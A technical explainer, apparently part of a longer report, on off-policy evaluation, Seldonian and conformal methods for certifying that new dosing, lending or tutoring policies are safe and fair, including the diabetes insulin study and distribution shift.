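A model that only makes predictions is simple to test for safety, because its predictions for past cases can be computed. Decisions are harder to test because, for example, a patient's record shows what happened after the dose the patient received, but not what would have happened after a different dose. Trying a new dosing policy on patients would show its effects, but it would expose them to the harm that the test is meant to rule out. A hospital therefore has to judge the new policy from records made under the old one. Judging one policy from another's records is called off-policy evaluation.

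### Importance sampling

Suppose a hospital's software chooses at random between a high and a low dose. It now gives the high dose 20% of the time, and the hospital is considering a policy that would give it 60% of the time. The records show harm after 10% of high doses and 2% of low ones. High doses would be three times as common under the new policy, so each high-dose record should count three times. Low doses would be half as common, so each low-dose record should count half.

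| Dose | Records | Patients harmed | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 20 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 60 |
| Low | 800 | 16 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | | | | 68 |

The old policy harmed 3.6% of patients, and the estimate for the new one is 6.8%.

This is importance sampling, and it follows from multiplying and dividing by the same number. Let π_old(*a*) and π_new(*a*) be the probabilities that the two policies choose action *a*, and let *h*(*a*) be the average harm after that action. The new policy's average harm is

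Σ π_new(*a*) *h*(*a*) = Σ π_old(*a*) × [π_new(*a*) / π_old(*a*)] × *h*(*a*)

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's decisions, with each harm multiplied by the weight in brackets. The hospital can estimate this average from its records without knowing how the drug works. If the policies depend on the patient's condition, the probabilities are those for a patient in that condition.

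The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisier than one from a direct trial. Its standard error with these 1,000 records is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 patients treated under the new policy. The old records are therefore about as informative as 350 records from the new policy. Guaranteed bounds loosen more, because a single record can now count as anything from 0 to 3. Hoeffding's margin triples from 3.9 to 11.6 points. The upper bound on harm is 18.4% with Hoeffding's inequality and 9.0% with Student's t.

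### Why long sequences break the method

Many policies make a series of decisions about the same person. The weight of a whole record is then the product of the weights of its decisions. After twenty doses, a patient who received the high dose every time has a weight of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A typical patient, with four high doses and sixteen low ones, has a weight of about 0.001.

The weights still average 1 over all possible records, but not in any sample of realistic size. Under the new policy, about three quarters of patients would receive eleven or more high doses out of twenty. Among 1,000 patients treated under the old policy, it is more likely than not that none received that many. If none did, the estimate leaves out the outcomes of those three quarters.

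Such estimates are usually too low and occasionally far too high. Underestimating a policy's performance is cautious, but underestimating its harm makes the policy look safer than it is. A confidence interval based on Student's t won't reveal this error, because the records that would widen the interval are missing.

One remedy is to change the policy less. If the new policy gives the high dose 30% of the time instead of 60%, the largest possible weight after twenty doses is about 3,300. By a standard measure, 1,000 weighted records then carry about as much information as 300 unweighted ones. At 60%, a million weighted records would carry about as much information as one unweighted record.

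Other remedies change how the estimate is calculated. Per-decision importance sampling weights the result of each step only by the decisions made up to that step, since later decisions can't have affected it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This reduces the noise, but with a single record the weight cancels and the estimate describes the old policy.

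Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this bias can make bounds based on a weighted estimate wrong much more often than the allowed 5% when the new policy is worse than the old one and there are few records. The bounds seldom made the new policy look better than the old one, so these errors matter little if the constraint is to do no worse than the old policy. They could matter more if the constraint is a fixed limit. For example, if the old policy harms 3.6% of patients and the limit is 5%, an estimate biased towards 3.6% could let through a policy that harms 6.8%.

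Enormous weights can also make a guaranteed bound too loose to be useful. On one of Thomas's simulated problems, where performance lay between 0 and 1, some standard lower bounds fell below −10⁴⁷. Capping every weighted result at some value *c* solves this. If no result is negative, capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the average of the capped results is also a lower bound on the true performance. The algorithm uses Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound as a lower bound, with the average and variance computed from the capped results and the last term multiplied by *c*. It chooses *c* using a twentieth of the records and computes the bound from the rest. To limit harm this way, the hospital would put a lower bound on the share of patients who come to no harm, because capping the weighted harms themselves would understate the largest ones.

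### High-confidence policy improvement

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues built these bounds into a policy improvement algorithm. Like the later regression algorithm, it selects a candidate and then runs a safety test. It uses a fifth of the records to search for a promising policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. The policy passes if the bound is at least ρ₋, the minimum performance set by the user.

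With few records, the search tends to overfit, so a second version mixes each candidate with the old policy. For example, if the old policy chose an action 40% of the time, an equal mixture must choose it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest.

Thomas and colleagues compared the cut-off bound with Student's t and a bootstrap that corrects for lopsided data. One test used a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The version with the cut-off bound improved on the old policy after 900 recorded attempts, or after 400 when it used mixtures. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50.

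They also ran the algorithm repeatedly, deploying each new policy and learning from the records it produced. This makes better use of data, because better policies produce records that are more relevant to the next improvement. With 200 attempts at the car problem, a single run of the Student's t or bootstrap version reached a performance of about 0.6, while repeated runs reached between 0.7 and 0.86. But the version they tested reuses old test records after those records have influenced later candidates, so its guarantee holds strictly only until the first change of policy. Even with fresh test records, the risk adds up over *k* rounds to as much as *k*δ. The 2015 paper prints 2δ, apparently by mistake.

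The best-known test, in online advertising, used a simulator rather than real customers. Thomas's dissertation explains that researchers at Adobe built the simulator from a Fortune 20 company's data. For each visit, up to ten, the policy used ten numbers describing the visitor to choose between two classes of advertisement.

No bad policy passed in the advertising test, and in the car problem fewer than 0.6% did, well below the 5% allowed. However, the advertising test had only ten runs, so its lack of failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

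In a larger advertising example in the dissertation, the old policy earned 4.3 clicks per 1,000 visits. Thomas used the simulated histories of 100,000 visitors to compute a guaranteed 95% lower bound of 4.5 for a new policy, which was enough to justify the change. The new policy's actual rate in the simulator was just under 5. A tenth of the histories came from a policy that chose advertisements at random, a common practice in the industry because it makes later analysis easier.

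In the 2015 experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the old policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, the algorithm can return a policy worse than the old one without violating its guarantee. A constraint that directly compares the new policy with the old one avoids this problem, provided the test accounts for uncertainty about the performance of both.

### RobinHood: one decision at a time

A lender usually makes one decision about each application, so each record has a single weight and the problem of long products does not arise. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. The algorithm receives a description of a person, chooses an action, and observes only that action's outcome. In a description of an online tutoring system, Schmucker (2025) contrasts contextual bandits with simpler methods that look for what works best for students overall, and with reinforcement learning,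 which also considers how teaching decisions work together over time.

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm that learns a policy offline, from stored records of past decisions. The user enters a formula for *g*. RobinHood bounds *g* by combining intervals, as Giguere's interface does, but estimates the new policy's results by importance sampling. It uses 40% of its training data to choose a candidate policy and the other 60% to test that policy.

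The supplement, *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, also proves that NSF answers eventually disappear as the data grow. The proof assumes that some policy lies inside the limit by more than a small fixed margin. With enough data, the search settles on a candidate that is inside the limit by at least half that margin. The candidate eventually passes because sampling noise keeps shrinking relative to the fixed margin as records accumulate.

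For the tutoring experiment, the researchers invented an arithmetic operator, $, so that nobody would already know it. To compute *A* $ *B*, you round *A*/10 up to a whole number and multiply by *B*, so 16 $ 4 is 8. Each person read one of several tutorials and then answered ten questions. One tutorial explained the operator with code and examples, another explained it in a convoluted way, and a third gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one.

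One version of the experiment used the first two tutorials and 1,988 people. The other used all three tutorials and 2,581 people, weighted to make the population 80% male. In such a population, a policy that misleads women can still have a good average score, so an algorithm that maximizes only the average may choose it.

The loan experiment used a public set of German credit records. One constraint limited the gap between men's and women's approval rates to 23 percentage points. As the number of training records grew, up to 400, RobinHood's results came steadily closer to those of methods without a safety test. Those methods soon met the constraint too, because the most profitable policies happened to satisfy it, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about whether RobinHood prevents unfairness. The third experiment used ProPublica's records on reoffending and limited differences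 in how a policy treats racial groups.

Metevier and colleagues report that RobinHood found fair policies in all three applications and that these policies performed competitively with other methods. They also used a simulator fitted to the loan records to compare RobinHood with algorithms that learn case by case. RobinHood kept its failure rate within the allowed 5%, but they acknowledge in the supplement that the comparison was not entirely fair because the other algorithms were designed for a different setting.

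It is also easy to write a constraint incorrectly. The supplement's formula for equalized odds compares women's false positive rate with men's true positive rate, and men's false positive rate with women's true positive rate. If a lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, for both sexes, the gap should be zero. The printed formula gives 1.4, so RobinHood would reject the policy at any sensible tolerance.

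A peer reviewer of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2019) asked why the algorithm returns NSF when it could return a policy that chooses at random, which would be fair. A random policy would work for a limit on approval rates, but it would fail in the three-tutorial experiment because a third of the women would still learn the wrong definition. Random choice gives everyone the same chance of each action, but the actions may not serve everyone equally well. Another reviewer objected to the word "fair" because fairness also depends on how people build and use a model.

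*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large data sets with many variables because it treats the score it optimizes as a black box and tries one policy after another. The paper also warns that RobinHood's guarantee can make the results overly conservative.

### The diabetes study

The fullest test of a baseline constraint is the diabetes study in the 2019 *Science* paper. Too little insulin before a meal leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years. Too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A simple calculator sets the dose:

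dose = (blood sugar − target) / *CF* + carbohydrates / *CR*

A doctor must adjust *CF* and *CR* for each person. If someone with a blood sugar of 133 mg/dL and a target of 108 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the dose is 8 units with a *CR* of 10 and a *CF* of 12.5. With a *CR* of 8.5 and a *CF* of 10, it is about 9.6 units. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the first pair of settings is close to ideal and the second causes frequent low blood sugar.

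Thomas and colleagues assumed that a doctor had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for *CR* and 10 to 15 for *CF*. The baseline policy drew a new pair of settings at random from these ranges each day. The algorithm could replace them with any of 27 smaller pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

The main objective penalized every minute's squared distance from the target, with distances below the target counting double. The constraint was that the penalty from readings below the target must not increase. This measure includes some harmless readings, but squaring keeps their influence small. A reading of 50 counts about ten times as much as a reading of 90. The allowed probability of failure was 5%.

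Choosing the settings once a day removes the problem of long sequences, because each day has one weight however many doses it contains. Each candidate range is four times as concentrated as the baseline, so a day's weight is 4 if its settings fell inside the candidate range and 0 otherwise. The algorithm drops the zeros and rescales, leaving a plain average over the days inside the range. With 75 days of records, each candidate's average covers about 19 days.

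The algorithm tested every candidate on all the records instead of splitting the data. It could do this because the 27 candidates were fixed in advance and it divided δ (5%) equally among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the baseline. A candidate passed if the worst plausible value of its penalty was no worse than the best plausible value of the baseline's. The algorithm returned the passing candidate with the best predicted result on the main objective.

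Thomas and colleagues simulated the patient with T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. The patient was one adult who ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. They ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm without the constraint.

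The constrained algorithm found a new policy in some trials with one month of data and in all of them with about five months. Every policy it found improved the main objective without increasing low blood sugar. For any given amount of data, 200 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1.5%.

The unconstrained algorithm always returned a policy, and with little data that policy often made low blood sugar worse. The algorithm's objective already penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar. A heavier penalty would not have solved the problem, because some of the policies were worse than the baseline even on the objective being optimized.

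From about 75 days onwards, the unconstrained algorithm was also safe in at least 95% of trials. The constrained algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee added little delay. The guarantee helped mainly in the early months, and by showing the user when the evidence was strong enough. Someone using the unconstrained algorithm on one patient would not know whether 75 days was enough.

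The algorithm used a second, inaccurate simulator to reduce noise in its estimates. It subtracted this simulator's prediction from each day's result and added back the average prediction, which does not bias the estimate. Without this step, the algorithm sometimes returned policies that increased low blood sugar, but in far fewer than 5% of trials.

Further experiments used 32 trials each. A constraint on the time blood glucose spent below 70 mg/dL needed more data, because most minutes of the day then provide no information. When the doctor's starting range was much worse, the algorithm reduced both the time glucose was too low and the time it was too high. In the main experiment, it had increased the time glucose was too high, which the constraint allowed. Thomas and colleagues also tried four constraints on ten simulated adults, without adjusting the doctor's range to suit each one. The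 failure rate stayed well below 5%.

The doctor's range does not explain the safety record, because the range included settings that cause frequent low blood sugar and the unconstrained algorithm used the same range.

The main practical difficulty is that the algorithm can only learn about settings the patient has tried, so somebody has to vary them, and here the variation included dangerous ones. The guarantee's baseline is this randomly varied treatment. A real patient would probably start with one fixed pair of settings, and switching to random variation could make that patient worse off before the algorithm does anything. The final policy could then improve on the baseline and still be worse than the original treatment.

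Thomas and colleagues state that the algorithm and its policies are not for clinical use. Their calculator does not account for insulin still active from earlier injections, and their simulation leaves out physical activity. They suggest running more realistic simulations before any trial. The guarantee also assumes the patient will respond to insulin in the future as they did when the records were made.

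### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should begin with the recorded probability of each action. Ideally, the software saved these probabilities at the time of the decision. If the hospital has to reconstruct them afterwards, the guarantee depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. For example, if the log gives the probability of a high dose as 20% when it was really 15%, the estimated harm under the new policy falls from 6.8% to about 5.4%.

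The weights should average 1, which provides a quick check on the log. Here they average about 0.88, and with 1,000 records chance alone would usually move the average by only about 0.03. Repeating the check for each group of patients can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average. The check is less useful for long sequences, where the average is often far below 1 even if the log is correct.

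The old policy must also have sometimes taken every action the new one might take. Suppose the new policy gives 10% of patients a very high dose that the hospital has never used, 50% the high dose and 40% the low one. The records contain no very high doses, so importance sampling counts their harm as zero and gives an estimate of 5.8%. If the very high dose would harm 30% of the patients who receive it, the true figure is 8.8%. The NeurIPS reviewers noticed that the RobinHood paper did not mention this requirement. Many public policy rules don't meet it, because they make the same decision every time so that people can understand them, which leaves no records of the alternatives.

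Hidden causes of past decisions are harder to detect. For example, doctors rather than software might have chosen the doses in the table, giving the high dose to the 20% of patients who looked frailest. If 10% of those frail patients and 2% of the others came to harm regardless of dose, the records would look exactly the same and the estimate would still be 6.8%, but the true rate of harm under the new policy would be 3.6%.

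That mistake would only block a harmless policy. If doctors instead reserved high doses for robust patients, high doses would look safer in the records than they are, and a dangerous policy could pass. Calculations on the records cannot reveal a cause that nobody wrote down, so the reviewer has to ask how people made the decisions and what they could see at the time. The problem does not arise if software made the decisions at random with known probabilities.

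Finally, the reviewer should ask for the effective sample size, which is the measure of information mentioned earlier:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 1,000 records in the table, it is 500. Even that is too optimistic for estimating harm. Most of the harm falls on the records with a weight of 3, so the 1,000 records were worth only about 350 direct observations. The formula also uses only the weights in the sample, so if the rare, heavily weighted records are missing, the result is much too high. When both policies are known, it is safer to calculate how large the weights could be and how often the old policy would produce the largest ones.

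## Using all the data, and adjusting a policy instead of rejecting it

The split-and-test algorithm has two drawbacks. It cannot use the records held back for the test to improve the model, and in the 2019 regression algorithm those make up 80% of the data. The test also can only accept or reject a model, so if a model slightly exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), even when a more cautious version would have passed. Newer methods reduce one drawback or the other, though some of them offer a different kind of guarantee.

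### Testing many settings on the same records

Many models have a setting that makes them more or less cautious. The hospital's screening model might give each patient a risk score and flag everyone above a cutoff. A lower cutoff misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms. With an ordinary safety test, the hospital must choose one cutoff before looking at the test records.

Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, lets the hospital test a whole list of cutoffs on the same records:

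1. Train the model on other data and list the cutoffs to consider.
2. For each cutoff, test whether the records rule out a true miss rate above the limit.
3. Correct for the number of tests, so that the probability of any unsafe cutoff passing is at most δ.
4. Choose freely among the cutoffs that passed, for instance the one with the fewest false alarms.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 50 cutoffs and a δ of 5%, each test uses 0.1%. Under the exact binomial limit, a cutoff can then miss at most 71 of 1,000 sick patients and still pass. If the hospital tested only one cutoff, that cutoff could miss up to 84.

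An ordered search avoids that loss. The hospital tests each cutoff at the full 5% level, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe cutoff can pass only if the first unsafe one in the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The hospital must fix the order before seeing the results, and one unlucky failure early in the list ends the search.

Learn then Test still requires data that were not used in training, but the hospital does not have to split those data again to choose a cutoff.

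### Several candidates from a small tuning set

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to policies that treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff. Its algorithm keeps the usual data split, but it can test several cutoffs instead of one, because a choice based on a fifth of the data is unstable.

It begins with the cutoff most likely to pass. It then considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains, adding each one only if the whole set is still predicted to pass. It uses the test records to simulate how the estimates for the chosen cutoffs vary together, and widens their margins just enough to cover them all. Neighboring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their estimates rise and fall together, and the correction is smaller than Bonferroni's.

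The algorithm also uses a less noisy estimate than plain importance sampling. It predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction errors. The guarantee relies on large samples, so the method is quasi-Seldonian in this report's terms.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on records of 33,797 unemployed people from a randomized experiment in France. Some had received counseling from a private provider and others from the public service, and the outcome was whether they had a job within six months. The baseline policy sent everyone to the private provider, and the alternatives sent people above a certain age to the public one. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 25,000 records. With a δ of 5%, the new method found a passing policy about 50% more often than a version of the 2015 policy improvement algorithm that used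 Student's t.

A version of the new method that tests only one cutoff achieved about the same increase, so on these data most of the benefit probably came from the better estimate. Testing several cutoffs helped most in a simulation where treatment affected only people at the two ends of the scale. With Hoeffding's inequality, the 2015 algorithm never found a policy in the job data. Even with 20,000 test records, its margin on the employment rate was almost 10 percentage points, far more than a change of counselor is likely to add.

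### Choosing and testing on the same data

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use all the data both to choose a policy and to test it, instead of splitting the data. Reusing records this way normally makes the test misleading, but if the choice hardly depends on any single record, the distortion is small, and a slightly stricter test can make up for it.

The researchers borrow a definition of stability from differential privacy, a field that limits how much a published result can reveal about one person. A selection is stable at level κ if changing one record never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of *e*^κ. To keep the overall failure rate within δ, the test then has to use a smaller allowance:

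δ′ = (δ − *s*) × exp(−*n*κ²/2 − κ√(*n* ln(2/*s*)/2))

Here *n* is the number of records, and the algorithm picks the *s* between 0 and δ that makes δ′ largest. With the researchers' settings (δ = 10% and κ = 0.1/√*n*), δ′ is about 8.1% at any sample size.

The algorithm, safe noisy policy learning (SNPL), works as follows:

1. Compute bounds on each candidate policy's results from all the records.
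2. Add random noise to each bound and to the passing mark, and put policies that pass on a shortlist until it is full.
3. Recompute the bounds for the shortlist without noise, using δ′ and correcting only for the length of the shortlist.
4. Return the passing policy with the best estimated result, or keep the baseline if none passes.

The main study used a randomized trial of text messages at a large consumer technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies for deciding which users got which treatment. A new policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline and could raise the cost of messages by at most 50%. With guaranteed bounds and samples of 12,000 records, SNPL found a passing policy in 99.3% of 300 simulations. Splitting the data, or applying Bonferroni's correction to all 2,949 policies, succeeded in at most 34%. SNPL's average gain in user retention was 150% larger than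 the best alternative's, and none of the policies it returned broke either limit.

"All the data" here means the about 13,000 records left for choosing and testing policies. The trial had about 1.2 million records, but most had already gone into building the candidate policies.

The noise in step 2 is also surprisingly large. With 12,000 records, the paper's formula adds noise with an average size of at least 29 to each bound, although the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the experiments followed the formula, the shortlist was close to a random draw of ten policies. Most of the 2,949 policies were probably safe, since a million earlier records had shaped them, and certifying ten is much easier than certifying 2,949.

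The artificial examples in the appendix fit this explanation. The effects were easier to detect there, and SNPL found a policy in only 19% to 23% of trials, with either 500 or 2,500 candidates. Bonferroni's correction succeeded in 54% to 63%. An analyst who expects most candidates to be safe could draw ten at random before looking at the test records, and would not need a stability correction.

### Limiting the average loss

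All the methods so far limit how often the algorithm returns something unsafe. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, limits the average loss instead. It requires a setting that can only reduce the loss as it gets stricter. The user picks the least strict setting for which

(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where each *L* is the loss on one calibration record, *B* is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit on the average. The *B* stands in for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet. The method works because the next case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

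With 1,000 sick patients and a limit of 10%, the hospital can choose a cutoff that misses 99 of them, because (99 + 1)/1,001 is just under 10%. The safety test allowed only 84 because it gives a different guarantee. If the hospital repeated the calibration many times with new patients, the cutoff's true miss rate would average just under 10%, but it would exceed 10% in about 48% of the calibrations and 11.6% in one out of 20.

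Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose 100 hospitals each calibrate a model, with a limit of 10% and a δ of 5%:

| True miss rates | Average | Hospitals above 10% | High-probability guarantee | Expected-loss guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% at 96 hospitals, 60% at 4 | 11% | 4 | Holds | Fails |
| 8% at 50 hospitals, 12% at 50 | 10% | 50 | Fails | Holds |

A health service that adds up missed cases across all its hospitals would prefer the second row. A patient who can go to only one hospital, or a regulator who licenses each model separately, has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee, preferably with a small δ. A hospital can convert a guarantee on the average into a high-probability guarantee, but only by setting a much lower limit on the average. To ensure that at most 5% of calibrations exceed 10%, it would have to limit the average to 0.5%.

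### When a stricter setting can do more harm

Some losses go up and down as the setting changes. Suppose a language model answers a medical question with three claims, and a filter removes those with confidence below a chosen threshold. The model assigns 90% confidence to a false claim, and 80% and 70% to two true ones. With the threshold at 60%, a third of the remaining claims are false. At 75%, half are false, and at 85%, the only remaining claim is false.

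Ordinary conformal risk control can stop at a setting that looks safe only by luck. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster and colleagues) introduces a generalized version that starts from the strictest setting and loosens it until the estimated average first exceeds α. This is not enough by itself to guarantee the limit, as a counterexample with three cases and an α of 10% shows:

| Setting | Loss, case 1 | Loss, case 2 | Loss, case 3 |
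|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Middle | 7.5% | 15% | 0 |
| Stricter | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Strictest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever two cases the method calibrates on, it picks the setting with the worst loss on the third. With cases 2 and 3, for example, it picks the loosest setting, where the loss on case 1 is 15%. The average loss is therefore 15%, not 10%.

Prinster and colleagues instead prove a limit of α + *K*ε. Here *K* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting, and ε (not the user's tolerance) is how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration record changes. The added term *K*ε is small if no single record has much effect on the chosen setting.

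The first experiment applied the method to answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave to several thousand medical questions. Another model had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. Over 25 random splits of the data, the generalized method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as the other methods, and often many more.

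One of those methods was Learn then Test, which removed more claims because it provides a high-probability guarantee, so the comparison is of limited use to someone who needs such a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the share of false claims in an answer jumps whenever the filter removes a claim, so *K* has no finite value. The experiment counted a claim as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo marked it as false. Researchers have since also applied conformal methods to the balance between helpfulness and harm in language models.

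### Adjusting a policy with a likelihood-ratio limit

A filter can remove a false claim, but no setting makes a given dose of a drug less harmful. Conformal policy control therefore changes how often the policy chooses each action. It starts with a safe policy, π₀, and an optimized policy, π₁, that may be unsafe, and combines them:

π_β(*a*) ∝ min(π₁(*a*), β π₀(*a*))

The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the optimized one.

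In the hospital example, there are two dosing policies and 1,000 records. Suppose the riskier high dose is also more effective, but the hospital wants no more than 5% of patients to be harmed.

| β | Share given the high dose | Estimated harm | Estimate with a worst-case record added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old policy) | 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1.09 | 35% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
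| 3 (new policy) | 60% | 6.8% | 7.1% |

The estimates use importance weights. As in conformal risk control, the last column includes an imaginary patient who is harmed and has the largest possible weight. The hospital raises β step by step and stops at about 1.09, before the value in this column exceeds 5%. With an ordinary safety test, the hospital would have rejected the new policy and left the high dose at 20%.

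The hospital can use the adjusted policy without retraining anything, through rejection sampling. The software draws an action from the new policy and either keeps it or discards it and draws again. With a β of 1.09, it keeps every low dose but only 36% of the high doses, so it discards about 38% of its draws. The extra draws matter little when the choice is between two doses, but they can be slow when each draw is a long text from a language model.

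Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε

where ε is now the average relative change in β when one record changes. If that were 0.5% for the hospital, the guarantee would be 5.5% instead of 5%. The smoothness problem from the medical questions does not arise, because the formula for π_β ensures that the policy changes gradually with β. But ε depends on the unknown source of the data, so the hospital can only estimate it.

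The guarantee also requires the old policy's true average loss to be within the limit, because the method falls back on that policy when the evidence is weak. It requires exact weights too, but these take too long to compute after several rounds of new policies, so the researchers approximate them. Their experiments with adjusted policies therefore tested a version without the exact guarantee.

In the second experiment, a model chose which records to learn from next in three data sets, covering robot arms, aircraft wing noise and health care use. The researchers declared unusual records off limits, which conflicted directly with the model's tendency to choose records with uncertain predictions. The method held violations to the target of 20% while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any limit.

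The third experiment used a small language model to propose sequences in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. Such a loose limit is sensible only when a violation does no harm beyond wasting an attempt. Neither experiment involved harm to people.

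### Can a Seldonian algorithm adjust someone else's model?

*Conformal Policy Control* describes the ability to adjust a policy as the greatest difference between its method and Seldonian algorithms. It argues that Seldonian algorithms can certify the solution they return but cannot regulate a model that a third party trained.

This claim is true of the safety test. If a vendor sells the hospital the new dosing policy, the test can reject it but cannot make it safer. The claim is too strong for the algorithm as a whole, because the designer decides which candidates to test and could include the versions of the vendor's policy with different values of β. Thomas and colleagues did something similar in 2015 when they mixed each candidate with the old policy.

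In the dosing example, the hospital could use Student's t with a δ of 5% to test these versions in order, starting from the old policy. The last version to pass would give the high dose to about 24% of patients, compared with 35% under conformal policy control. The hospital would give up some of the benefit in exchange for a limit that holds in about 95% of runs and not just on average.

Conformal policy control cannot regulate every outside model either, because it requires the probability that the model assigns to each action, and a vendor may provide only the actions.

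### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| There are plenty of data, and the user must be able to defend each release | Split and safety test | Probability of returning an unsafe model |
| A trained model has a setting to adjust, and each release still needs a δ | Learn then Test | The same |
| The policy is a cutoff on a score, and the effects are small | CSPI-MT | The same, with large samples |
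| There is a long list of policies that are mostly safe, but the data are noisy | SNPL | The same |
| A stricter setting never increases the loss, and the total harm over many uses matters most | Conformal risk control | Average loss |
| The loss can rise and fall with the setting | Learn then Test, or generalized conformal risk control | Probability of an unsafe setting, or average loss plus a slack |
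| A useful policy is too risky, a safe one exists, and both policies' probabilities are known | Conformal policy control | Average loss plus a slack |

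## When conditions in use differ from those in the test

All the guarantees described so far assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test data. Importance sampling corrects for a change of policy, but not for a change in the people it is applied to. If the population changes after the test, or people with the same characteristics start to behave differently, δ no longer limits the chance of harm. The same is true if a model behaves differently in the test than in use. More test data would not help, because they would only make the estimates for the test conditions more precise.

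Researchers call a difference between the test data and the data met in use distribution shift. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify shifts by what changes. For a lender, the main types might look like this:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | The share of each group | The bank opens branches in a town with more older people |
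| Covariate | Applicants' characteristics, but not how repayment depends on them | Incomes fall, but people with a given income repay as before |
| Label | How many people repay, but not what repayers and defaulters look like | Defaults become more common among otherwise similar applicants |
| Concept | How repayment depends on the characteristics | Rents rise, so people with a given income default more often |

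Most real shifts combine several of these. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) trained income predictors on 2014 census data from US states and applied them to data from 2018. They found that four years of ordinary change can make such a model less accurate and less equal between groups.

### When the mix of people changes

Suppose a lender limits the gap between men's and women's approval rates to 5 percentage points, and its model approves these shares of applicants:

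| Applicants | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Old | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| All, if 20% are old | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| All, if 60% are old | 56% | 48% | 8 points |

The model meets the limit when 20% of applicants are old but breaks it when 60% are, although it assesses each applicant exactly as before. The gap exceeds 5 points once more than 30% of applicants are old.

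This calculation assumes that men and women have the same mix of ages. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men are old, the gap is 12 points.

Giguere and colleagues (2022) developed the Shifty algorithms for this problem in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. These algorithms need information about the new population's makeup, but no records from it. If the user knows the new share of each group, the algorithm reweights the records to match. If older applicants make up 20% of the records but are expected to make up 60% of the new population, each older applicant's record gets a weight of 3 and each younger applicant's record a weight of 0.5. These are the same weights as in the dosing example, so 1,000 records again have an effective sample size of 500. The algorithm then computes its upper bound on *g* from the weighted records.

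If the user knows only a range for each share, the algorithm finds the mix within those ranges that gives the worst bound, and returns the model only if that bound is at most zero. Suppose the lender expects between 10% and 28% of applicants to be old. The worst true gap in that range is 4.8 points, so the model is safe, but showing this would take a lot of data.

Both versions assume that only the groups' shares of the population change, so older applicants in the new population must resemble those in the records. The user also has to choose the right groups. A lender who expects the age mix to change differently for men and women would need to enter four groups, such as older women and younger men, rather than two age bands.

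Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian students' records and on Adult, a US census data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They reported that Shifty kept its fairness guarantees under both known and bounded shifts and, with enough data, was as accurate as other methods.

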